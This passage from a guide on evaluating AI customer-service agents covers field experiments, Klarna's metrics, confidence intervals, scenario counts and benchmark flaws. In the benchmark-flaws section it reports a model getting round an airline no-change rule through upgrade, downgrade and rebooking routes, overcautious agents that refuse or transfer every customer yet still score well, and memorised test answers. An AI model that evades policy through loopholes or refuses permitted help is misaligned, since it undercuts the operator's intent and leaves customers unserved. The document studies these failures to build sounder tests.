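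The length of the window matters too. The first Taobao experiment counted three days and the second seven, so their rates of 38% and 43% aren't directly comparable. Even a seven-day window can miss a customer who doesn't worry about a missing refund until the second week. Very short windows are useful for finding chats that ended too soon, because a customer who returns within ten minutes has probably left one.

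### Human-like wording

A live test of naturalness would keep the agent, its policy and its tools the same and randomise only how it talks, or whether it opens by saying it is an AI. Neither Taobao experiment did this. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings of the agent's unaided chats to how it communicates, because its customers came back no more often than workers' customers did. They also report that the agent's failed attempts could make customers doubt who or what they were talking to. But these customers had already dealt with one chatbot and may have expected a person, so disappointment at meeting another machine could also explain the ratings.

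Wang and colleagues cite several earlier field experiments, including one by Xu, Dai and Yan on voice chatbots, as evidence that customers' reactions depend on how human an AI system seems, whether they know it is an AI, and how much experience they have with such systems. They also describe a 2023 field experiment with a voice system in a call centre. The system reduced complaints in some cases, but when it misheard callers, more of them asked to speak to a person and the results got worse.

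Two studies of suggestions to workers come closest to testing the effect of wording itself. One is a randomised experiment by Zhang and Narayandas, published in 2026 and summarised by Ni and colleagues. An LLM's suggestions made workers' messages more empathetic and more informative, and customers' mood improved. Because empathy and information increased together, their effects on mood can't be separated. The suggestions also worked poorly when the customer was already dealing with an earlier failure.

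The GPT-3 assistant had extra training to favour empathetic replies and suggested phrases to workers such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers became more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, but their answers to the satisfaction survey didn't change. Friendlier wording may therefore make the conversation easier for the worker without making the customer more likely to recommend the service.

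The handed-over chats on Taobao also suggest that warmth has a limited effect on ratings. An LLM judge scored the workers' empathy after they took over on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average was between 1.69 and 1.73 whatever the reason for the handover. The change in ratings for the same chats ranged from zero to a fall of 0.93. With unhappy customers, the differences were in how hard the workers looked for a solution and how late they joined the chat.

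### Klarna's figures

Companies seldom publish experiments and instead publish totals. The best-known come from Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. One month after introducing an assistant built on OpenAI's models, Klarna (2024) reported that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of all its customer service chats. According to the company, the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time workers and matched them on customer satisfaction. Klarna also reported that repeat inquiries had fallen 25% and that customers finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

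These figures correspond to standard measures in the industry. Each one can improve while the service stays the same or gets worse.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can improve without better service |
|---|---|---|
| Handling time | Average time to finish a chat | The agent closes chats early, or takes only the easy ones |
| Containment | Share of chats that end without a human worker | Customers can't find a way to reach a person and leave |
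| Resolution rate | Share of chats counted as resolved | The company counts silence from the customer as success |
| Repeat contact | Share of customers who return with the same issue | Customers give up, or phone instead |

Klarna's two-thirds resembles a containment rate, but some of those conversations may have ended with a worker. The Taobao agent shows how misleading containment can be. Customers rated its contained chats, the 35% that it finished alone, 0.86 points lower than a worker's. The 44% that a program passed on because they were too difficult count as containment failures, but customers rated them as highly as a worker's. A company that trained its agent to raise containment would be aiming for more of the chats that customers rated lower.

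The fall from 11 minutes to 2 has a similar weakness, because the first number comes from chats that workers handled and the second from chats that the assistant handled, which were probably simpler. Klarna's own figures give some support for this. At 160 hours a month, 700 workers put in about 6.7 million minutes, or 2.9 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Either the workers would have handled nearly four 11-minute conversations at a time, or the assistant's conversations were short to begin with.

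The drop in repeat inquiries is the most interesting claim, since neither Taobao experiment found a clear drop, but it is also the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page about the company as a customer, lists the same figures without a starting rate or the number of days in the window.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, changed course on using AI to cut costs. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a Bloomberg report, quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began a pilot with remote workers, initially two, so that customers could always reach a person. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first".

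When Klarna went public that September, it was still saying that the chatbot did the work of 700 staff and had cut resolution times from 11 minutes to 2, according to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). Those figures may have been accurate all along. Handling time, the number of workers replaced and a satisfaction score from the customers who chose to answer can all look good while the chief executive hears from other sources that service is poor.

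The savings are also hard to attribute to the assistant, which started work in early 2024. Fintech Takes, a newsletter, used the company's stock market filing to trace its spending on customer service and operations. That spending had already fallen 16% in 2023, from $287 million to $240 million, and it fell another 15% in 2024, to $203 million.

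## Comparing agents on a few scripted scenarios

A company usually has to choose an agent before it has live ratings or data on repeat contacts, so it writes some scenarios, runs each agent through them and compares the scores. A small set takes little effort to write, but chance and faults in the scripts have a large effect on the result.

### Eight passes against six

Suppose agents G and H each go through the same ten scenarios once. G passes eight and H passes six, or 80% against 60%.

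Each figure is an estimate of the rate the agent would reach over a very large number of similar conversations. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated experiments, includes the true rate about 95% of the time. The simplest formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which puts G between 55% and 105%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values:

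(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed pass rate, *n* is the number of conversations and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from 49% to 94% for G and from 31% to 83% for H. Even an agent that passed all ten scenarios would have an interval of 72% to 100%.

The two ranges overlap a great deal, but they ignore the fact that both agents faced the same scenarios. A paired comparison uses it.

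| | H passes | H fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| G passes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| G fails | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Both agents passed or both failed in six of the scenarios, so those six can't show which agent is better. G won three of the other four. If the agents were equally good, each of those four results would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 3 to 1, in either direction, would be 10/16. This is the exact version of McNemar's test, which gives a p-value of 0.63. A rough interval for the gap in pass rates runs from G being 57 points better to H being 17 points better.

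The test has little power with so few scenarios. Five disagreements that all favor the same agent give a p-value of 0.063, so an agent needs at least six wins, even with no losses, to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. With ten scenarios, the test can detect an agent that is much worse than its rival, but not one that is only somewhat worse. A p-value of 0.63 also doesn't show that G and H are equal. If both had a 70% chance of passing every scenario, their pass counts would still differ by two or more in about 46% of such comparisons.

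### How many scenarios it takes

The number of scenarios needed depends on the size of the gap the tester wants to detect. Testers often aim for 80% power, which means that a real gap of that size would give a significant result in 80% of experiments. If each agent gets its own set of scenarios, the number per agent is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

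where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true pass rates, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the 5% threshold and the 80% power.

| True pass rates | Scenarios per agent |
|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |

Testing both agents on the same scenarios can reduce the number of scenarios needed. If the true success rates are 80% and 70%, and one agent passes where the other fails on 20% of scenarios, about 150 scenarios are enough to detect the difference reliably. If the agents' results are independent, they will differ on 38% of scenarios, and pairing doesn't reduce the number needed. Running each agent once on the 50 airline scenarios in τ-bench can reliably detect only a gap of about 25 points or more in an unpaired comparison.

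Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, deliberately damaged a τ²-bench agent by removing the tool that cancels reservations. The damaged agent passed 27 of the 50 airline scenarios, compared with 25 for the intact one. In the shop setting, the score rose from 20 to 21 of 48 after a similar change.

Three airline scenarios that needed the missing tool went from pass to fail, but enough others went from fail to pass, apparently by luck, to hide the loss. Yadav calculated intervals with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of scenarios at random from the original ones, recomputes the difference each time and keeps the middle 95% of the results. With 50 scenarios, the intervals extended about 15 points on either side of the measured difference.

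Yadav counted a fault as detected if the pass rate fell by more than ten points and the interval excluded zero. The 50 hand-written scenarios detected none of seven faults in the airline agent. A language model generated another 90 scenarios from the airline's policy, and these detected one fault, which made the agent hand every customer to a human worker.

Adding more scenarios in the same mix wouldn't have helped much, because only three of the 50 hand-written scenarios both needed the cancellation tool and passed with the intact agent. Losing the tool could therefore lower the overall pass rate by at most six points, although the pass rate on the seven scenarios that involved cancellations fell by 43 points. A tester can calculate the six-point limit before changing the agent, and a low limit means that the set needs more scenarios that use the tool.

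That figure was also partly luck. Yadav ran the seven scenarios three more times with each agent. The damaged agent passed none of its 21 conversations, and the intact agent passed three, all on the same scenario. Two of the intact agent's three original successes did not recur, and the estimated drop shrank to 14 points.

### Scenario, trial and judge

A score varies from one test to another for up to three reasons. The test may contain easy or hard scenarios, the agent may do well or badly on a given attempt, and an LLM judge may rate the same conversation differently on a second reading. Statisticians measure each kind of variation by its variance, the square of the standard deviation. The standard error of an average score, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is then

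standard error = √(scenario variance / *S* + trial variance / (*S* × *T*) + judge variance / (*S* × *T* × *J*))

with *S* scenarios, *T* trials of each and *J* ratings of each conversation.

Suppose the scenario variance is 0.05, the trial variance is 0.15, and there is no judge variance because a program does the scoring. For a pass-or-fail score, the total variance of 0.20 corresponds to a pass rate of about 72%.

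| Design | Conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, run once | 10 | 0.141 |
| 10 scenarios, run five times | 50 | 0.089 |
| 50 scenarios, run once | 50 | 0.063 |
| 10 scenarios, run 100 times | 1,000 | 0.072 |

Fifty conversations give a more precise result if they come from 50 scenarios than from ten. Repeats can't make up the difference, however many there are, because repeating a scenario doesn't show how the agent would handle a different one. A tester who treats 50 conversations from ten scenarios as independent will report a standard error of 0.063 when the correct figure is 0.089.

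Repeated trials are still useful. They are needed to estimate pass^k, and another run takes only computing, whereas a person has to write and check each new scenario. They also help when nearly all of a company's contacts fall into ten types and the test has one good scenario for each. The scenarios then cover the types of interest instead of sampling from a larger set, so only the trial variance matters, and five runs of each scenario give a standard error of 0.055.

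Repeats are also more useful for comparing two agents than for measuring one. The more the same scenarios are hard for both G and H, the more of the scenario variance cancels out of the difference between them. If it cancels completely, ten scenarios run five times each and 50 scenarios run once each both give a standard error of 0.077 for the difference.

Bogavelli and colleagues measured the three kinds of variance for four of their voice agents. The table gives the range across those agents. A program scores task completion and turn-taking, so those scores have no judge variance.

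| Measure | Scenario | Trial | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 33–47% | 53–67% | |
| Turn-taking | 7–22% | 78–93% | |
| Faithfulness | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Conversation progression | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Conciseness | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |
| Speech fidelity | 0–21% | 69–80% | 10–28% |

Across all the measures that a model judged, including one for how well the agent transcribed names and codes, trial-to-trial variation made up 40% to 80% of the variance and the judge 6% to 38%. The judge's share covers only random differences between ratings of the same conversation, not consistent bias. If the judge accounts for 35% of the variance, rating each conversation three times instead of once removes 23% of the total variance, while tripling the number of scenarios removes 67%.

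The same analysis shows that some measures need far fewer conversations than others. In one breakdown, differences between the systems explained 63% to 73% of the variance in turn-taking but only 3% to 21% in task completion. A tester can tell from a handful of calls which voice agent pauses too long, but needs hundreds to find out which one solves more problems. Even with 213 scenarios and five runs of each, the intervals for the accuracy result extended 3 to 5 points on each side.

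In the airline scenarios, 27% of the variance in task completion came from differences in how hard the scenarios were for all the systems, and another 12% came from scenarios that suited some systems better than others. Comparing agents on the same scenarios removes the variance from overall difficulty, but the choice of scenarios can still favor one agent.

Bogavelli and colleagues also checked how much a score depends on the number of runs, with the scenarios held fixed. For accuracy, 95% of single-run scores fell within a range 0.085 wide, and 95% of three-run scores fell within a range 0.034 wide. These ranges are somewhat too narrow because the researchers drew all the runs from the same five. For independent sets of three runs, the range would be about 0.054 wide.

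### Faulty scripts

Running more conversations reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct errors in the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit by Cuadron and others that found errors in 24 of the original 50 τ-bench airline scenarios, so they used only the other 26. Leaving out the faulty scenarios raised accuracy for all their agents and made most agents' stated confidence more accurate. An agent that is sure of a correct solution looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong.

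Later corrections fixed only some of these errors. *J-tau*, published in October 2026, found that 6 of the 50 airline scenarios and 12 of the 114 shop scenarios in the current benchmark were still invalid, or about 10% overall. In some, the instructions didn't determine which payment card to use. One answer key required a flight that took seven and a half hours with layovers, although the customer had asked for three hours or less. Another used the wrong price for a garden hose. Three shop scenarios required the agent to refuse an exchange for an identical item, although the policy contains no such rule.

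Errors like these affect good agents most. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% of its attempts at the six faulty airline scenarios in English, and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model, passed 33%. On the repaired Japanese versions, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 78% and gpt-oss-20b 11%. Translation doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement, because it scored about ten points lower in Japanese than in English on the airline scenarios that needed no changes. Each pass rate on the six scenarios comes from only 18 conversations, but the faulty versions clearly hid a large gap between the two models.

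J-tau's researchers looked for invalid scenarios by running each one three times with a single model, GLM-5.2, and inspecting those it failed at least twice. This method would miss a scenario with a loose key that passes bad conversations. The researchers acknowledge that relying on one model may have introduced a bias. GLM-5.2 also plays the customer in their benchmark and is among the best open models as an agent, although the results don't show that screening the scenarios or playing the customer helped it.

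J-tau also reports a flaw in how the benchmark calculates scores. When an agent returns an empty reply or a badly formatted tool call, the program treats this as a technical error and retries up to three times. If the problem persists, it leaves the conversation out of the average. This hardly matters for most strong agents. But the small model Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline conversations with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%, the highest of the 11 models in that comparison. When J-tau counted these conversations as failures, the score fell to 28.7%. In the phone company setting, it fell from 98.7% to 52.0%.

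A company can easily make the same mistake in its own tests, since crashed conversations look like missing data. Publishing the number of conversations left out for each agent is a simple safeguard. A small model near the top of a leaderboard is a good reason to ask for that number.

The wording of the test's instructions can favor one model. The standard instructions call for output in JSON, a structured text format. In Japanese, this led Kimi-K3 to send customers JSON instead of sentences, which probably lowered its score.

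### Agents that score by doing nothing

An end-state check gives a proper refusal and no reply the same score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect on the original τ-bench in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In 38% of the airline scenarios and 6% of the shop scenarios, the request is impossible and the agent should refuse it. An agent that returns nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline scenarios, while the agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

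The later version also has many such scenarios. According to *Veritas* (2026), which studies automatic checks for agent tasks, the reference solution does not change the database in 24 of the airline scenarios.

Zhu and colleagues also found a way to exploit the search for required text. In 2% of the airline scenarios and 3.6% of the shop scenarios, the required answer is text taken directly from the database. An agent that sent the customer the entire database would pass these scenarios, even though it would also expose every other customer's records.

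Overcautious agents, which a company might plausibly sell, gain from the same weakness as an agent that never replies. One of Yadav's damaged agents was told to transfer every customer to a human worker, and the share of airline conversations with a transfer rose from 36% to 84%. On the generated scenarios, its score on the end-state check fell by only 7 points at the airline and did not fall in the shop. Its score from an LLM judge reading the same transcripts fell by 22 points at the airline and 20 in the shop. The judge was the same model as the agent and the simulated customer, and it agreed only modestly with the end-state check, so the size of these falls is uncertain, but they still show why a tester needs a second kind of score.

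If the correct outcome in four of the ten scenarios that G and H faced was to refuse the customer's request, an agent that did nothing would score 40%, and H's 60% would look much less impressive. A tester should therefore run a do-nothing agent on the same scenarios and publish its score as a baseline.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks, only one of which concerns customer service. Seven had flaws in how they set up tasks, and seven in how they scored results. None met all the reporting criteria, which include statistical significance and comparisons with suitable baselines.

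### A solution nobody foresaw

An answer key can also mark a conversation wrong when the agent did something the key's writer hadn't thought of. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, gives an example from the airline scenarios. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move a flight by two days. The policy forbids changes to such flights, and the key lists a refusal as the correct response. But the policy also lets any customer change cabin, and tickets in higher cabins can be changed. Claude Opus 4.5 offered to upgrade the ticket first and then move the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure, although the customer would get the new date by paying more.

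In the announcement, Anthropic calls the solution "insightful" and legitimate. It is more critical in the system card, the longer accompanying document about the model's tests. There it says that the behavior conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy and describes a second route, in which the model canceled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this did not count as a "modification". Some of the sequences ended with a downgrade back to the cheaper cabin, which makes the upgrade look like a way around the rule. When Anthropic stated in the policy that the aim was to prevent any path to a change, the model stopped using these routes.

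Whether the upgrade was good service depends on why the airline forbids changes, and the policy didn't include the reason. If the airline wants to sell more expensive tickets, it might welcome an upgrade. If it wants to stop customers from getting flexible travel at the lowest fare, it would not, especially if the customer later downgraded. An agent's score on such a scenario mostly measures whether it guessed the same intention as the person who wrote the answer key.

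Anthropic corrected the airline scenarios to address loopholes and other problems in the instructions and scoring, and submitted the new version to Sierra. The corrections changed the ranking of Anthropic's own models.

| Model | Original airline scenarios | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

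Correcting the scenarios turned a tie between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 into a ten-point gap and eliminated Sonnet 4.5's seven-point lead over Opus 4.1. Anthropic advises against using the original airline scenarios to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy. It also stood to benefit from corrections that helped its newest model. Outsiders can check each change because the changes are public, but a benchmark is more trustworthy if the person who corrects it doesn't know which agent each correction will help.

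A company can guard against this problem by reading every failed conversation before accepting the score. If the agent found an acceptable route that the key omits, the tester should add it to the key and rescore all the agents, because rescoring only the favorite would bias the comparison.

### Choosing what to report afterwards

Suppose the company that tested G and H also recorded naturalness, turns, words per reply, satisfaction and several other scores. With ten independent measures and two equally good agents, the chance that at least one measure shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real measures overlap, so the chance is usually somewhat lower. But a team that prefers G can usually find a measure or a set of weights that puts G ahead.

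The Holm–Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of false positives when a tester runs many tests. The tester orders the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. If the smallest of ten p-values is 0.02, its corrected value is 0.20 and none of the ten results is significant. Bogavelli and colleagues used this correction when they tested the effects of accents and noise.

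Choosing the measure, the threshold and the analysis before the test gives better protection. Yadav set the ten-point threshold in the experiment plan, along with alternatives of 5 and 15 points, and labeled everything devised afterwards as such. The generated scenarios detected only one fault, which had lowered the score by 14 points. With a threshold of 15, they would have detected none, so anyone who chose the threshold after seeing the data could have reported either result.

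Looking at small groups of scenarios after the fact carries the same risk, although it can help whoever maintains the agent. When Yadav deleted the airline's 24-hour cancellation rule from one agent's policy, the agent did 31 points better on the 13 scenarios that the rule affected. With the rule in place, the agent had been applying it too strictly and refusing customers it should have helped. A tester should still confirm this finding on new conversations before acting on it.

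Rerunning a test and keeping the best result is another way to choose after seeing the results. If an agent has a 70% chance of passing each of ten scenarios, it will pass eight or more in a single run about 38% of the time, and the best of three runs will reach that score about 76% of the time.

### Tuned agents and familiar tests

Developers improve an agent by running it, reading the failures and rewriting its instructions. If they use the test scenarios for this, the score no longer reliably predicts how the agent will handle other customers. Some of the improvement may be real, but some comes from instructions that fit those scripts.

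Chance alone can make an agent appear to improve greatly. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the instructions on the same ten scenarios, and every version has a true pass rate of 70%. There is about a 96% chance that at least one version passes nine or ten scenarios, and about a 44% chance that at least one passes all ten. The developer will keep the version with the highest score, but its expected score on the next ten conversations is still seven.

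The usual remedy is to develop the agent on one set of scenarios and run a second set only once, at the end. A team with ten scenarios can't do this well, because five are too few to give a reliable measurement. It would do better to write more scenarios than to tune against the ones it has.

Published scores can involve tuning too. For the τ²-bench scores in its system card, Anthropic added a passage to the agent's instructions to address known failures with the standard instructions. In the phone setting, it also changed the simulated customer's instructions because the customer sometimes ended the conversation incorrectly. Anthropic disclosed both changes and applied them to all three of its models, so the comparison among those models is reasonably fair. But readers comparing these scores with another company's can't assume that the other agent got the same help.

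The test may also have been in the model's training data, since the τ-bench scenarios and their answer keys are public. Anthropic describes a general process for removing test material from training data, which deletes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences match a test, and documents with a canary, a distinctive string that test writers include so that developers can find copies.

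Some test material still ended up in the training data. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out a wrong fraction, 27,903/32,768, on a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The problem asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which would have been 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization and found reworded questions and solutions in the data.

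As OpenRouter argues, memorization helps less in a customer-service conversation, but an agent could still learn from the scenarios that a certain customer should be refused or that a certain loophole counts as a failure. A tester can check for this by changing the names, prices and dates in the database, recalculating the answer key and running the agent on both versions. An agent that does much worse on the altered version may have been relying on memory. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that benchmarks generate such variations routinely, partly so that agents can't look up the answers online.

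A company's private scenarios are safer as long as nobody publishes them, but they can still go out of date. Yadav points out that a company may change its agent's policy and tools every week without updating its scenarios, which then can't test the newer rules.

### A minimum report

Readers can judge a small comparison only if the tester publishes enough about the method. The table lists the minimum, filled in for G and H, with some details invented for the example.

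| Item | G and H |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | 10, written by the support team before either agent was chosen; 4 require a refusal |
| Trials | 1 per scenario for each agent; no conversations left out |
| Simulating model | GPT-4.1, with the same instructions for both agents |
| Intervals | G 80% (49% to 94%); H 60% (31% to 83%) |
| Paired difference | G alone passed 3, H alone passed 1; p = 0.63; gap of 20 points (−17 to +57) |
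| Separate scores | Completed requests, refusals, naturalness and turns, each for both agents; a do-nothing agent scores 40% |
| Human-checked sample | All 20 conversations, read by someone who did not know which agent was which |

The report should name the model that plays the customer, because changing it can move the score by several points. When each scenario is run more than once, confidence intervals should come from resampling whole scenarios instead of single conversations. The tester should also state which score was the main one and when they chose it.

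The human check matters most when the rest of the evaluation is automatic. The person needs the policy, the final database and the transcript, and should read successes as well as failures, because a scoring key that is too loose produces errors only among the successes. In a larger test, a random sample is enough, but if a person reads 30 conversations and finds no scoring errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%, as large as the gap between many competing agents.
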